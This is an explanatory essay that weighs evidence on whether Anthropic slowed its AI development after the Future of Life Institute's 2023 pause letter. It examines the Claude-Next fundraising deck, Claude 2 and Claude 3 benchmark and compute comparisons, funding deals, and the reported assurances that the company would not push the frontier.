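# Did Anthropic slow down after the 2023 pause letter? The Claude-Next plan, Claude 2 and the Responsible Scaling Policy

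## What the 2023 letter asked and what would count as slowing

In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was the newest large language model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and had learned from vast quantities of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, was one of the few companies building models near that level. Within the six months, reporters obtained an Anthropic plan for a much stronger model, and the company released Claude 2 and published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which tied its future training to safety measures. Whether this counts as carrying on regardless or as a kind of restraint depends largely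 on what "slowing down" means.

Anthropic was then about two years old. Dario Amodei had founded it in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and Fortune (2025) attributed his departure to differences over AI safety. Amodei told the magazine that after OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, his group strongly believed both that more compute (calculating power) would keep making models better, almost without end, and that scaling up was not enough by itself. Anthropic released its first model, Claude, on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

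### The request and its limits

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, with no fixed end. People often remember it as a call to stop developing AI altogether. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Meanwhile, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Any system that followed these protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

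The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), posted on 31 March, says the pause concerned only the largest training runs, by what FLI called "a very small pool of actors". FLI was not asking for a halt to all AI research and development, or for companies to withdraw systems already on the market. A company could therefore keep selling its chatbot, improving it and studying its faults throughout the six months without going against the request. It could also train a new model, as long as the model was no more powerful than GPT-4. FLI did not address the case of a stronger model that had finished training before the letter and was waiting for release. On a literal reading, releasing it would have been allowed, since the request covered training and not deployment (making a trained model available to users).

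The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" was harder to define. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out on 29 March that the signatories had not defined power. FLI replied two days later that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for it, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it did not name one. Outsiders could not easily work out a threshold from GPT-4 itself, because OpenAI had declined to publish the model's size or training compute. A laboratory with better methods or data can also get more capability from the same amount of compute, so it might build a model stronger than GPT-4 with a smaller run. Judging whether a company crossed the GPT-4 limit therefore requires choosing between measured capability and compute, which could lead to different conclusions.

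The letter is also ambiguous about who was supposed to pause first. Its opening sentence is an unconditional appeal to every lab. The later demand that the pause include "all key actors" reads more like a proposal for a pact, and FLI's explanation leans the same way. FLI suggested that the companies would probably like to pause but felt competitive pressure to keep training larger models, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. On this reading, a company that carried on after its rivals had ignored the letter broke no agreement, because none existed. The lack of an agreement would be a weak excuse, though, for a company that never said it would join one.

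### Three tests

Three separate questions tend to get run together under the heading of whether Anthropic slowed down:

1. Did Anthropic train a model above the GPT-4 limit between 22 March and 22 September 2023?
2. Did it go slower than it otherwise would have?
3. Did it announce a pause that outsiders could check?

A company can stay under the GPT-4 limit without slowing down. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi concluded that the proposal's direct effect would be to delay GPT-5's training by six months, "if it is even happening yet", and that the pause was valuable almost entirely as a symbol and a precedent. In April 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. If so, OpenAI was meeting the letter's central request that spring just by keeping to its existing schedule. A company could also slow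 down by postponing a giant training run from April to August out of caution, and still breach the limit in August.

Judging whether Anthropic slowed down requires comparing what it did with what it would have done otherwise, which nobody observed. The best substitute would be to compare its actions with internal plans, including dates and budgets, from before the letter. Comparing Anthropic with a competitor is a poor substitute. Axios (2023) described Anthropic that July as known for being slow and careful to deploy its technology, with a chatbot that had taken longer to reach the market than products from OpenAI and others. That is some evidence of a cautious habit, but a habit that predates the letter cannot show that Anthropic changed course after it. A startup may also train its next model later than it would like because it is short of money or chips, not because it is cautious.

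A model's release date shows only that its training had finished by then, not when the training took place. OpenAI responded to the letter by saying that it had spent more than six months on the safety and alignment of GPT-4 after training it. ("Alignment" is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend.) If Anthropic took equally long over Claude 2, which it released in July 2023, the main training run ended in January, about two months before the letter, though the gap may well have been shorter. Similarly, a run that began in August 2023 might not have produced a public model until 2024, well after the six-month pause would have ended.

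A public pause is the easiest of the three to look for, because a company would have had to announce it. Verifying that the company had kept to it would have been harder. Kahn noted that the signatories had not explained how verification would work, and he quoted the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who opposed the moratorium and saw no realistic way to implement it without government enforcement. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside each company with access much like an employee's. He called this the key step in making any commitment on pace verifiable. In 2023 a company could at least have stated publicly what it was not training and until when.

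### The order of events

| Date (2023) | Days from the letter | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March | 14 before | Anthropic publishes *Core Views on AI Safety*, a statement of its strategy |
| 14 March | 8 before | OpenAI releases GPT-4; Anthropic releases the first Claude |
| 22 March | 0 | Date of FLI's letter |
| 6 April | 15 | Press report on Anthropic's fundraising deck and its plan for "Claude-Next" |
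| 11 July | 111 | Anthropic releases Claude 2 |
| 19 September | 181 | Anthropic publishes the RSP |
| 22 September | 184 | The six months end |

The start of the six-month period is slightly uncertain. Mathews (2023) wrote in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam* on 30 March that the letter had come out the day before, a week later than the date it carries. The discrepancy may have arisen because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) circulated the text under embargo and somebody shared it on social media too early. FLI counts from 22 March, and marked the end of the period on 22 September in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Both Claude 2 and the RSP fall within the six months on either count, with Claude 2 on day 104 and the RSP on day 174 if counting from 29 March.

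Anthropic set out its strategy in *Core Views* two weeks before the date on the letter, so *Core Views* cannot have been a reply to it. The fundraising deck is harder to date, because a press report on 6 April shows only that the plan existed by then. If Anthropic wrote the deck before the letter, the deck is evidence of the original plan and gives a baseline for judging whether the company slowed down. In that case, the deck cannot by itself show that Anthropic heard the appeal and continued anyway.

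### What Anthropic said at the time

On 29 March an Anthropic spokesperson told Kahn that the company thought "it's helpful that people are beginning to debate different approaches" to making AI development and deployment safer, and referred him to an earlier company blog post on AI safety, most likely *Core Views*. The spokesperson neither endorsed nor rejected a pause, and did not offer to join one if other laboratories did.

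Dario Amodei did not sign the letter. As of 5 May, FLI's list of the most prominent signatories included three researchers from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and the chief executives of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, but nobody from Anthropic. The letter had 27,565 signatures by then, so an Anthropic employee may still have signed. Two months after the letter, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, signed a much shorter statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Fortune (2023) listed her among the leading figures who had not signed the earlier letter, and noted that the new statement left out the contentious call for a pause.

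A search for comments Dario Amodei made on the letter in those six months found none, though he may have made some. His testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July, reproduced in Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*, suggests what he preferred. Amodei warned that within two to three years AI systems might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. In his opening statement he recommended securing the supply chain for AI chips and models, testing and auditing new models, and funding research on how to measure their dangers. New models would have to pass a set of safety tests before being released to the public. This would restrict deployment, whereas FLI had wanted to restrict training, so a company could fully support the tests and still train models as fast as it liked.

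Amodei was blunter in September 2026, in the essay that proposed embedded evaluators. He wrote that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense back then", linking to the FLI letter, because nobody could have put the extra time to good use. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were incapable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying them for alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. An essay written three years later is imperfect evidence of what Anthropic decided in the spring of 2023. But Amodei was by then arguing for a slowdown and had good reason to mention any earlier one at Anthropic, and his remarks on 2023 don't mention one.

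### FLI's own verdict

In *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) told its subscribers that "a pause never materialized" and that the race between AI companies had, if anything, intensified. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make it respectable to discuss one.

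FLI's review on the letter's first anniversary, *The Pause Letter*, was harsher. In it, Aguirre (2024) concluded that the AI companies had admitted the danger and had not paused: "If anything they have sped up". Anthony Aguirre was FLI's executive director and hardly a neutral judge, but nobody seems to have disputed that there was no public pause. His claim about speed is weaker as evidence about Anthropic in particular. He supported it with the industry's vast investments in infrastructure for training larger models, and he did not examine the companies individually or ask what any of them would have built without the letter.

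One passage of the review applies more closely to Anthropic, though Aguirre did not name the company. He wrote that even companies that take safety seriously had settled on "aggressively experimenting until their experiments become manifestly dangerous", and would only then consider a pause. This is an unfriendly but fair description of a conditional pause, in which a company promises to stop only when some stated condition is met. Anthropic had published a policy of that type three days before the six months ran out. Aguirre objected that waiting for manifest danger is like braking only once the front wheels are over the edge of a cliff.

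## The case that Anthropic did not slow: the Claude-Next plan and Claude 2

FLI judged the industry as a whole. The case against Anthropic in particular rests on a plan the company showed investors, the money it then raised, and its release of Claude 2 within the six months and Claude 3 in March 2024.

### The Claude-Next deck

On 6 April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a fundraising deck in which Anthropic described a planned model, provisionally named "Claude-Next", that would be ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day. Anthropic expected to spend about $1 billion over 18 months and wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years. It estimated that training would take on the order of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications. The company told investors that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy".

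The deck is good evidence of intent, since Anthropic was asking people for large sums on the strength of it. Startups do inflate their ambitions in such documents, and this plan depended on money that Anthropic did not yet have. The reported figures also include no date for the start of training. They cannot show what Anthropic trained between March and September 2023, or whether it had begun on Claude-Next at all. (The most disputed sentence in the deck, about leading companies getting "too far ahead", concerns Anthropic's motives more than its pace.)

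Anthropic probably drew up the deck before the letter. Press accounts put the company's valuation at $4.1 billion in a March funding round, while *What is Anthropic?* (Confino, 2023) put it at nearly $5 billion in a May round. These may well be the same round. If so, Anthropic was already talking to investors around the time the letter came out, and the deck can serve as the baseline for what it did afterwards.

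### Ten times as capable, on half the compute

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates from the hardware and the length of the run that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, and labels the estimate low-precision. The 10²⁵ FLOP given for Claude-Next is a little under half of that. But "on the order of" 10²⁵ usually covers anything from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵, or from a seventh of GPT-4's compute to one and a half times as much. If compute sets the GPT-4 limit, Claude-Next could have been above or below it.

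If capability sets the limit, whether the plan would have breached it depends on which model Anthropic was comparing Claude-Next with. A model ten times as capable as GPT-4 would be more powerful than GPT-4 on any definition, so building it would clearly be a breach. But OpenAI released GPT-4 only on 14 March, and if the deck was written before then, it would have compared Claude-Next with an older, weaker model.

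"Ten times as capable" also has no agreed unit. If Anthropic meant ten times the compute, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP implies a comparison model of 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4, so the comparison cannot have been with GPT-4. Ten times GPT-4's compute would have been 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In Epoch AI's list of the largest known models, which runs to mid-2025, only xAI's Grok-3 has an estimate above that. The deck's two descriptions are consistent only if Anthropic was comparing Claude-Next with a model much smaller than GPT-4, expected most of the improvement to come from better methods and data, or was using "capable" loosely.

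None of these readings does much to defend Anthropic's intentions. Customers could already pay for GPT-4 by April, and it seems unlikely that investors would put up billions for a model meant to be worse.

The $1 billion is a poor guide to the size of the run. In an interview after Claude 3 came out, Dario Amodei said that training then-current models cost around $100 million, give or take a factor of two or three, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten*. If a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about the same, it would have used about a tenth of the budget, or a third at most. The rest could have gone on salaries, experiments, running Claude for customers, or further training runs.

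### The money

In May 2023, two months after the letter, Anthropic announced that it had raised $450 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Spark Capital, with Google, Salesforce and Zoom among the other investors. It planned to spend the money on its products, safety research, staff and helping businesses that would "responsibly deploy Claude". Anthropic did not mention building or delaying a larger model in the announcement.

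On 25 September, three days after the six months ended, Amazon announced that it would invest $1.25 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $4 billion in all. Confino reported that Anthropic would run most of its work on Amazon's cloud and use Amazon's chips, including Trainium, which is designed for training models. The companies had worked together since the spring, when Anthropic began offering some of its models through an Amazon service. Deals of this size take weeks or months to negotiate, so Anthropic was almost certainly arranging its future supply of computing power during the six months.

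Together the two deals committed $1.7 billion to Anthropic less than six months after the TechCrunch report, with another $2.75 billion possible. The total could reach $4.45 billion of the $5 billion that Anthropic had hoped to raise in two years. A company that had decided to slow down would have had little need for funding ahead of schedule, although it might have taken the money anyway while investors were willing.

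The timing of the funding weakens the case slightly. During the six months, Anthropic had only $450 million in new money from these deals, less than half of what it had planned to spend over 18 months. It also had earlier funds, including $300 million that Google had invested in late 2022. This money would have covered one run at the price Amodei later gave, so Anthropic could probably have afforded to start a GPT-4-sized run that summer. It was less able to fund the whole programme in the deck. If the company moved more slowly on Claude-Next than it had hoped, lack of money is as good an explanation as caution.

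### Claude 2 against its predecessor and GPT-4

Claude 2 came out on 11 July, just under four months after the first Claude. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 2* (2023), compares it with the previous version, Claude 1.3, on three public tests: the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam, HumanEval (Python programming problems) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The GPT-4 scores below are OpenAI's published results, as collected in Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024).

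| Test | Claude 1.3 | Claude 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam, multiple choice | 73.0% | 76.5% | 75.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 56.0% | 71.2% | 67.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.2% | 88.0% | 92.0% |

The programming score improved a great deal and the other two only a little. Claude 2 was also twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses on an internal test of harmful prompts. It accepted up to 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, enough for a book, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases upgraded Claude 2 AI chatbot with improved safety and coding* (2023) noted that Anthropic had already raised the limit from 9,000 tokens earlier in the year. The length of the answers did grow, from about 400 words to about 3,000.

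According to DailyAI, which drew on TechCrunch, Anthropic's head of go-to-market, Sandy Banerjee, presented Claude 2 as an optimised version of Claude 1.3. That description suggests a small step, which fits the bar exam and mathematics scores better than the programming score. It also counts against the idea that Claude 2 was Claude-Next under another name, since a company planning a tenfold advance would be unlikely to describe the result that way.

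Claude 2 beat GPT-4 on two of the three tests in the table, which would put it over the limit, but the comparison is not fair. GPT-4's bar exam score comes from a separate study, not from OpenAI, and a gap of 0.8 points on a 200-question exam is fewer than two questions. For the mathematics score, OpenAI had given GPT-4 extra training on examples and showed it five worked solutions before each problem. The HumanEval score is for the original GPT-4, and researchers later reported higher scores for a newer version.

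Claude 2 and GPT-4 can be compared better, though indirectly, through Claude 3 Haiku. When Anthropic released the Claude 3 family, it reported that Haiku, the smallest model, matched or beat Claude 2 on most text tasks. The same report gives scores for both Haiku and GPT-4 on twelve general tests, and Haiku trails on nine of them. It scored 75.2% against GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and 73.7% against 83.1% on a mixed set of hard reasoning problems. If Claude 2 was usually no better than Haiku, it was weaker than GPT-4 overall, except in programming. Jim Fan, a research scientist at the chip maker Nvidia, likewise judged Claude 2 "not quite at GPT-4 yet but catching up fast" when it came out.

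Evidence about compute supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Claude 2 is missing from Epoch AI's list of 33 models trained with an estimated 10²⁵ FLOP or more, so Anthropic probably used less than half of GPT-4's compute on it. However, Epoch AI separately lists 22 models that it believes fall below that level but cannot confidently rule out. It also examined Anthropic's releases only briefly compared with Google's or OpenAI's. No published estimate of Claude 2's training compute was found.

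Claude 2 therefore fell outside FLI's request, since it was weaker than GPT-4 on most of the evidence and the request did not cover releases. Anthropic may also have finished most of the training before the letter. In October, the programmer and blogger Willison (2023) posted a note that gives December 2022 as the end of Claude's training data, with some knowledge of early 2023. That would be consistent with a main training run around the turn of the year, with later rounds of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) adding the more recent material.

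Claude 2 does, however, count as evidence that Anthropic did not slow down. Until July, only users Anthropic had approved could talk to Claude. They numbered in the hundreds of thousands, while ChatGPT had more than 100 million users. Claude 2 was open to anybody in the United States and the United Kingdom, so Anthropic made its technology available to far more people in the middle of the six months. It also said it had "an exciting roadmap of capability improvements" for Claude 2, which it would deploy "slowly and iteratively". That phrase is about how the improvements would reach the public and doesn't show how fast the company was developing them.

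Anthropic stated in Claude 2's technical documentation that it had trained the model to handle 200,000 tokens, but at launch it offered customers only half that many. Someone judging by the product alone would have underestimated what Anthropic had already built.

### When Anthropic trained Claude 3

Claude 3 is more relevant to the GPT-4 limit. Its largest version, Opus, outscored the original GPT-4 on nearly every general test that Anthropic reported. The lead was narrow on MMLU (86.8% against 86.4%) and wide on HumanEval (84.9% against 67.0%) and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (50.4% against 35.7%). GPT-4 scored slightly higher on the law school admission test and two parts of the graduate school entrance exam. If Anthropic was training Opus before 22 September 2023, it was training a system more powerful than GPT-4 during the six months, at least by capability.

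The answer is less clear when measured by compute. Epoch AI estimates 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Opus, about three quarters of its figure for GPT-4. It plotted test scores against compute for models where it knew both, then read off the compute that Opus's scores would imply. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that size in either direction gives a range from 0.7 × 10²⁵ to 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with GPT-4 in the middle. Because the estimate comes from test scores, it is not an independent check on the capability comparison.

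The estimate does match the deck, however. Anthropic had told investors it would train a model with something like 10²⁵ FLOP, and about a year later it released one of roughly that size. Opus is the natural candidate for Claude-Next, but this is inferred from its scale and date, and Opus only edged past GPT-4 on MMLU, so it was not ten times as capable in any obvious sense. If Opus was Claude-Next, its release is the best available evidence that Anthropic kept to its plan. The deck's 18 months of spending would have run until about October 2024, and Opus was on sale by March 2024. Anthropic may have originally wanted the model even sooner.

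Whether Claude 3's training overlapped with the six months depends on when the run began, and there is little evidence about that. Anthropic trained Claude 3 on public web data "as of August 2023" and announced it in March 2024. Laboratories generally assemble most of their data before the main run. If Anthropic did so, the run started in August at the earliest and could have overlapped with the six months by three to seven weeks, depending on when in August the collection stopped. But a laboratory can also add newer data partway through the run or during fine-tuning, in which case the run could have started earlier in the summer.

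The main run could equally have started in the autumn. Anthropic had about six months between the end of August and the release to complete the main run, the fine-tuning and several rounds of safety testing. If the main run took three months, which is plausible for a model of this size, a run started in late August would have ended in late November. One started in early October would have ended in early January, leaving two months before the announcement, which is tight but possible. Either way, unless the main run lasted only a few weeks, Anthropic had much less time for safety work after training than the six months or more that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.

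Two further details in the document weakly favour the later date. Anthropic trained Claude 3 on hardware from both Amazon and Google, and its large deal with Amazon dates from 25 September, but it could have rented Amazon's machines before then as an ordinary customer. It also trained the model on a principle about respect for people with disabilities, taken from research it published in October 2023. Some of the fine-tuning therefore took place in the autumn or later, but this is little evidence of when the main run happened.

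A Californian law, AB 2013, requires AI companies to publish when they first used each dataset in developing a model. It covers models released since 2022 but has not helped so far. *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston's critical reading of the company's disclosure under this law, found that it gave no such dates, yet calls it possibly the best in the industry.

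## The case that Anthropic held back: its reasons for building near the frontier

Anthropic kept building models in 2023. The best defence of its conduct is that a company worried about AI has to build strong models to study them, and that Anthropic showed its caution in what it released.

### The argument in *Core Views*

The fullest statement of these reasons is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), where the argument runs roughly as follows:

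1. Safety researchers make fast progress only by experimenting on real AI systems, because nobody can predict most failures from the armchair.
2. Many of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human level.
3. Some safety methods work only on large models.
4. Methods may behave differently as models grow, so researchers have to keep testing them on larger ones.
5. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models can produce convincing proof.
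6. An organisation that puts safety first therefore has to work with models near the frontier.

Anthropic conceded that its preference for experiments does not by itself justify building near the frontier, since small models might have been good enough to experiment on. It argued that they were not, because large models differ in kind from small ones and sometimes gain abilities suddenly. It gave two examples of methods that need large models. In Constitutional AI, a model learns to follow a written list of principles, partly by criticising its own answers. In debate, models argue against each other before a judge. Both methods depend on a model that can spot a bad argument, so if either fails with a small model, researchers learn little about whether the method works.

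The argument depends largely on the point about near-human systems, which gives weaker support for building near the frontier in 2023. Amodei later thought that year's models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the worst dangers. If he was right, being near the frontier in 2023 was valuable mainly because it kept Anthropic in a position to study stronger models later.

Anthropic admitted that its argument created "a difficult trade-off". It had to make every effort not to speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers with systems "far behind the frontier". It also said that it generally did not publish research aimed at making models more capable, because it did not want to accelerate progress. This was a form of restraint, but Anthropic gave up little by it, since a company has commercial reasons to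 keep such research secret anyway.

### What the argument implies for a pause

"Far behind the frontier" is a loose standard, and a six-month pause at GPT-4's level would not obviously have left Anthropic that far behind. Claude 2 was still weaker than GPT-4 in July, so Anthropic could have stayed within the limit and still given its researchers better models than they had. The frontier would not have moved if every laboratory had complied, and Anthropic would have lost six months at most if it had complied alone. OpenAI, its main rival, said in April that it was not yet training GPT-5. The argument in *Core Views* is a good reason not to stop training altogether, but FLI had asked only for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

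The argument also doesn't settle whether to sell the models, since a laboratory can study a strong model without offering it to the public. Anthropic's one argument for deployment in this passage was that an organisation needs practice in building safety research into real systems quickly. The larger reason is probably money, because a company can pay to train frontier models only if it has customers, or investors who expect it to have them. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, Perrigo reported Amodei's forecast that training a frontier model would cost about $1 billion that year, and noted that, on the current trend, the next generation would cost about $10 billion.

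In *Anthropic*, a note last updated on 7 April 2023, Matuschak complained that *Core Views* did not discuss incentives. Matuschak argued that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all "face enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that the company had not explained how they would resist or discussed how its actions would affect other laboratories. Matuschak also quoted Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, which runs a forum for AI safety researchers. Habryka thought that the plan relied on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and that without such trust it merely added another competitor to an arms race. These are fair criticisms of the document, but they do not show that Anthropic gave in to the incentives.

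*Core Views* also allows for a halt. It describes scenarios ranging from one in which existing safety methods are nearly sufficient to one in which nobody can make advanced AI safe. In the worst case, Anthropic's job would be to "sound the alarm". In a slightly better one, the world might concentrate on safety research while "halting AI progress in the meantime". Anthropic said it should always act as if it might be in such a scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

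This last sentence is closer to FLI's position than Anthropic's conduct was, since the company kept training while it looked for evidence of danger. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that if safety proved close to impossible, he would want to take "very strong evidence" of it to governments. He did not think he could credibly warn them of a clear and present danger yet.

### The first Claude

Anthropic most clearly gave something up when it delayed releasing the first Claude. *Core Views* says the company trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began deploying Claude only once the gap between the model and the best public systems had narrowed.

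According to Perrigo, Anthropic finished training the model in the summer of 2022, about three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November. Anthropic then had about 50 employees, and Amodei worried that a release would trigger a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he said Anthropic had delayed the release by roughly six months and had been unsure whether the model was safe. Six months is about right if the delay began in late August 2022 and ended with the public release on 14 March 2023. If it began when Anthropic finished a first version in the spring, it lasted at least nine months.

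According to NDTV, Amodei said on a podcast in 2026 that holding Claude back had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. He thought the world had "gained a few months" in return. Three months is a reasonable upper estimate if a public Claude would have had the same effect as ChatGPT, because Claude could have come out three months before it. The gain may have been smaller, since a company can start a race without releasing anything if its rivals find out what it has. One forum user guessed, with only about 30% confidence, that OpenAI developed ChatGPT partly because somebody there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude.

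Even so, this is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders would forgo money to avoid a race. The company described the decision publicly before the letter came out, so it did not invent the story in reply to calls for a pause. But it made the decision months before the letter, and it held back the release of a model it had already trained, while FLI wanted labs to stop training.

By the time of the letter, Anthropic's reason for holding back also no longer applied. It had been willing to wait while it thought it was ahead, but Amodei recalled on the podcast that once somebody else had released a chatbot, Anthropic concluded that the arms race had begun and that it could now release its own. When the letter came out, ChatGPT had been available for almost four months and GPT-4 for eight days.

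### The reported assurances

After Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, several people said they thought the company had promised never to push the frontier by releasing a model clearly better than any competitor's.

The best-known account comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. According to a commenter in the forum discussion *Anthropic AI made the right call* (2024), Moskovitz thought after talking to Amodei that the company had made a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Moskovitz spoke with Amodei directly, but he reported his understanding of the conversation rather than Amodei's words. His original post has disappeared, so his account survives in other people's quotations.

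Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, gave a fuller account in the comments on *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* (2024). Gwern had discussed Anthropic's plans with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT came out. Gwern understood that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only "second-best models" to the public and catch up only after somebody else raised the standard. This account is also first-hand, but Gwern wrote it about 17 months after the conversation and called it an impression.

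The other accounts are second-hand and weaker. A later essay critical of Anthropic reported that Nishad Singh had formed the same impression as Moskovitz. Singh is a former executive of FTX, the cryptocurrency firm that had invested $500 million in Anthropic. A forum user also reported that an unnamed Anthropic employee had described the idea as widespread in 2022. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had seen what the employee wrote, replied that the user had described it inaccurately.

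Anthropic's public statements were vaguer. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from June 2024, says that not advancing the frontier was "definitely Anthropic's vibe around 2022" but not a firm public commitment. For example, it quotes an employee, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had said that the company wanted to avoid making things worse by advancing capabilities or feeding race dynamics. On a podcast run by FLI, Amodei advised against "racing ahead" and against building models "way bigger" than those of other organisations. He wanted safety researchers to work on models reasonably close to the state of the art.

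The podcast remark is about the size of the models Anthropic would train, which was also FLI's concern. The promise that Moskovitz and Gwern describe covered only releases. On Gwern's account, Anthropic could train as large a model as it could afford if it didn't release it, so it could have kept the promise and still breached the GPT-4 limit. If the promise was in place by October 2022, Anthropic would have released a model weaker than GPT-4 in 2023 even without FLI's letter.

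Anthropic employees have generally answered that the company never promised not to push the frontier. Hubinger, who joined in 2023, said he had understood the strategy as thinking carefully about releases and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work, never as a rule against advancing the state of the art. He attributed the confusion to "an honest miscommunication coupled to a game of telephone". Other employees told a critic that not pushing the frontier might have been among the company's "de facto strategic priorities at the time", but was never an explicit commitment.

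Distortion through retelling can explain the rumours, but not why Moskovitz and Gwern, who both spoke to Amodei directly, came away with similar beliefs. Most likely, Amodei described what Anthropic then intended to do, and his listeners took it as a promise. That would also fit the employees' version. If Amodei knew how Moskovitz had understood him, he still treated an investor poorly.

### "Too far ahead for anyone to catch up"

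The fundraising deck seems to contradict these assurances. Anthropic told investors in it that the companies training the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Several people in the Claude 3 discussion took this to mean that Anthropic was racing to build human-level AI. One argued that if Amodei had told investors he hoped for an insurmountable lead and told Moskovitz he would avoid any meaningful lead, one of the statements was a lie.

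Gwern disagreed, despite having reported one of the assurances, and argued that a company can be too far ahead to catch without releasing its best model. Suppose two companies lead the field and hold stronger models in reserve. A newcomer might spend $10 billion to overtake them. The leaders could then cut their prices or release the stronger models, leaving the newcomer in third place with few customers. Investors who foresee this would not fund the newcomer. Another commenter suggested that Anthropic could aim to stay well ahead of new entrants such as the French company Mistral while keeping level with OpenAI or slightly behind it.

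Critics found this strained. "Anyone" would normally include OpenAI, and they doubted that investors would put in billions knowing that the product would never be much better than the main competitor's. Gwern replied that a startup had raised tens of billions while telling investors to think of their money as "in the spirit of a donation", an apparent reference to OpenAI.

The wording slightly favours Gwern. Anthropic wrote of "companies" in the plural, which suggests a leading group, and of training the best models, not releasing them. Amodei may also have changed his mind once the race had begun, which would reconcile the statements. Gwern's conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, and the press reported on the deck more than four months after the release. One commenter suspected such a change in late 2022 or early 2023. Nobody has established when Moskovitz had his conversation.

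On either reading, the sentence gives Anthropic a motive not to slow down. If the company believed that no one could catch up with the leaders of 2025/26, losing six months in 2023 could have kept it from being one of them.

### Claude 2 and Claude 3 as tests

Claude 2 fits the second-best policy, and Gwern cited it as an example because it was weaker than GPT-4. But a company that was trying its hardest with less money than OpenAI would have released the same kind of model. We would need to know whether Anthropic had a much stronger model in July 2023 that it chose not to release, and there is no public evidence that it did.

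Claude 3 is harder to reconcile with the view that Anthropic held back, because Anthropic claimed in its announcement that Opus outperformed its peers on most of the common tests. The company also called being at the frontier of AI development "the most effective way to steer its trajectory" and promised frequent updates over the following months.

The comparison favored Opus because Anthropic had used OpenAI's published scores for the original GPT-4, then a year old, and mentioned only in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for the newer GPT-4 Turbo. The person who started the forum discussion compiled the published results and found that a GPT-4 Turbo model from November 2023 beat Opus on every test with scores for both, though its scores came partly from prompts that engineers had tuned for those tests. Another user tried several models on 267 New York Times word puzzles,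 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 to Opus's 27.3. But nobody had GPT-4 Turbo results for GPQA, the science test where Opus had its most impressive lead, and some users who tried Opus for real work preferred it. Perrigo called Claude 3 "by some measures" the most capable AI system then available to the public.

Whether Anthropic broke its word therefore depends on the version of the promise. Opus was probably the best public model for some purposes, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to release only second-best models. But it was at most a modest improvement on what OpenAI already sold, so Anthropic could argue that it had not "meaningfully" advanced the frontier. That argument would conflict with its own advertising. One critic in the discussion said Anthropic was misleading people either way, because if Opus did not outperform its peers, the announcement was wrong, and if it did, the company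 had let people believe something false about its plans.

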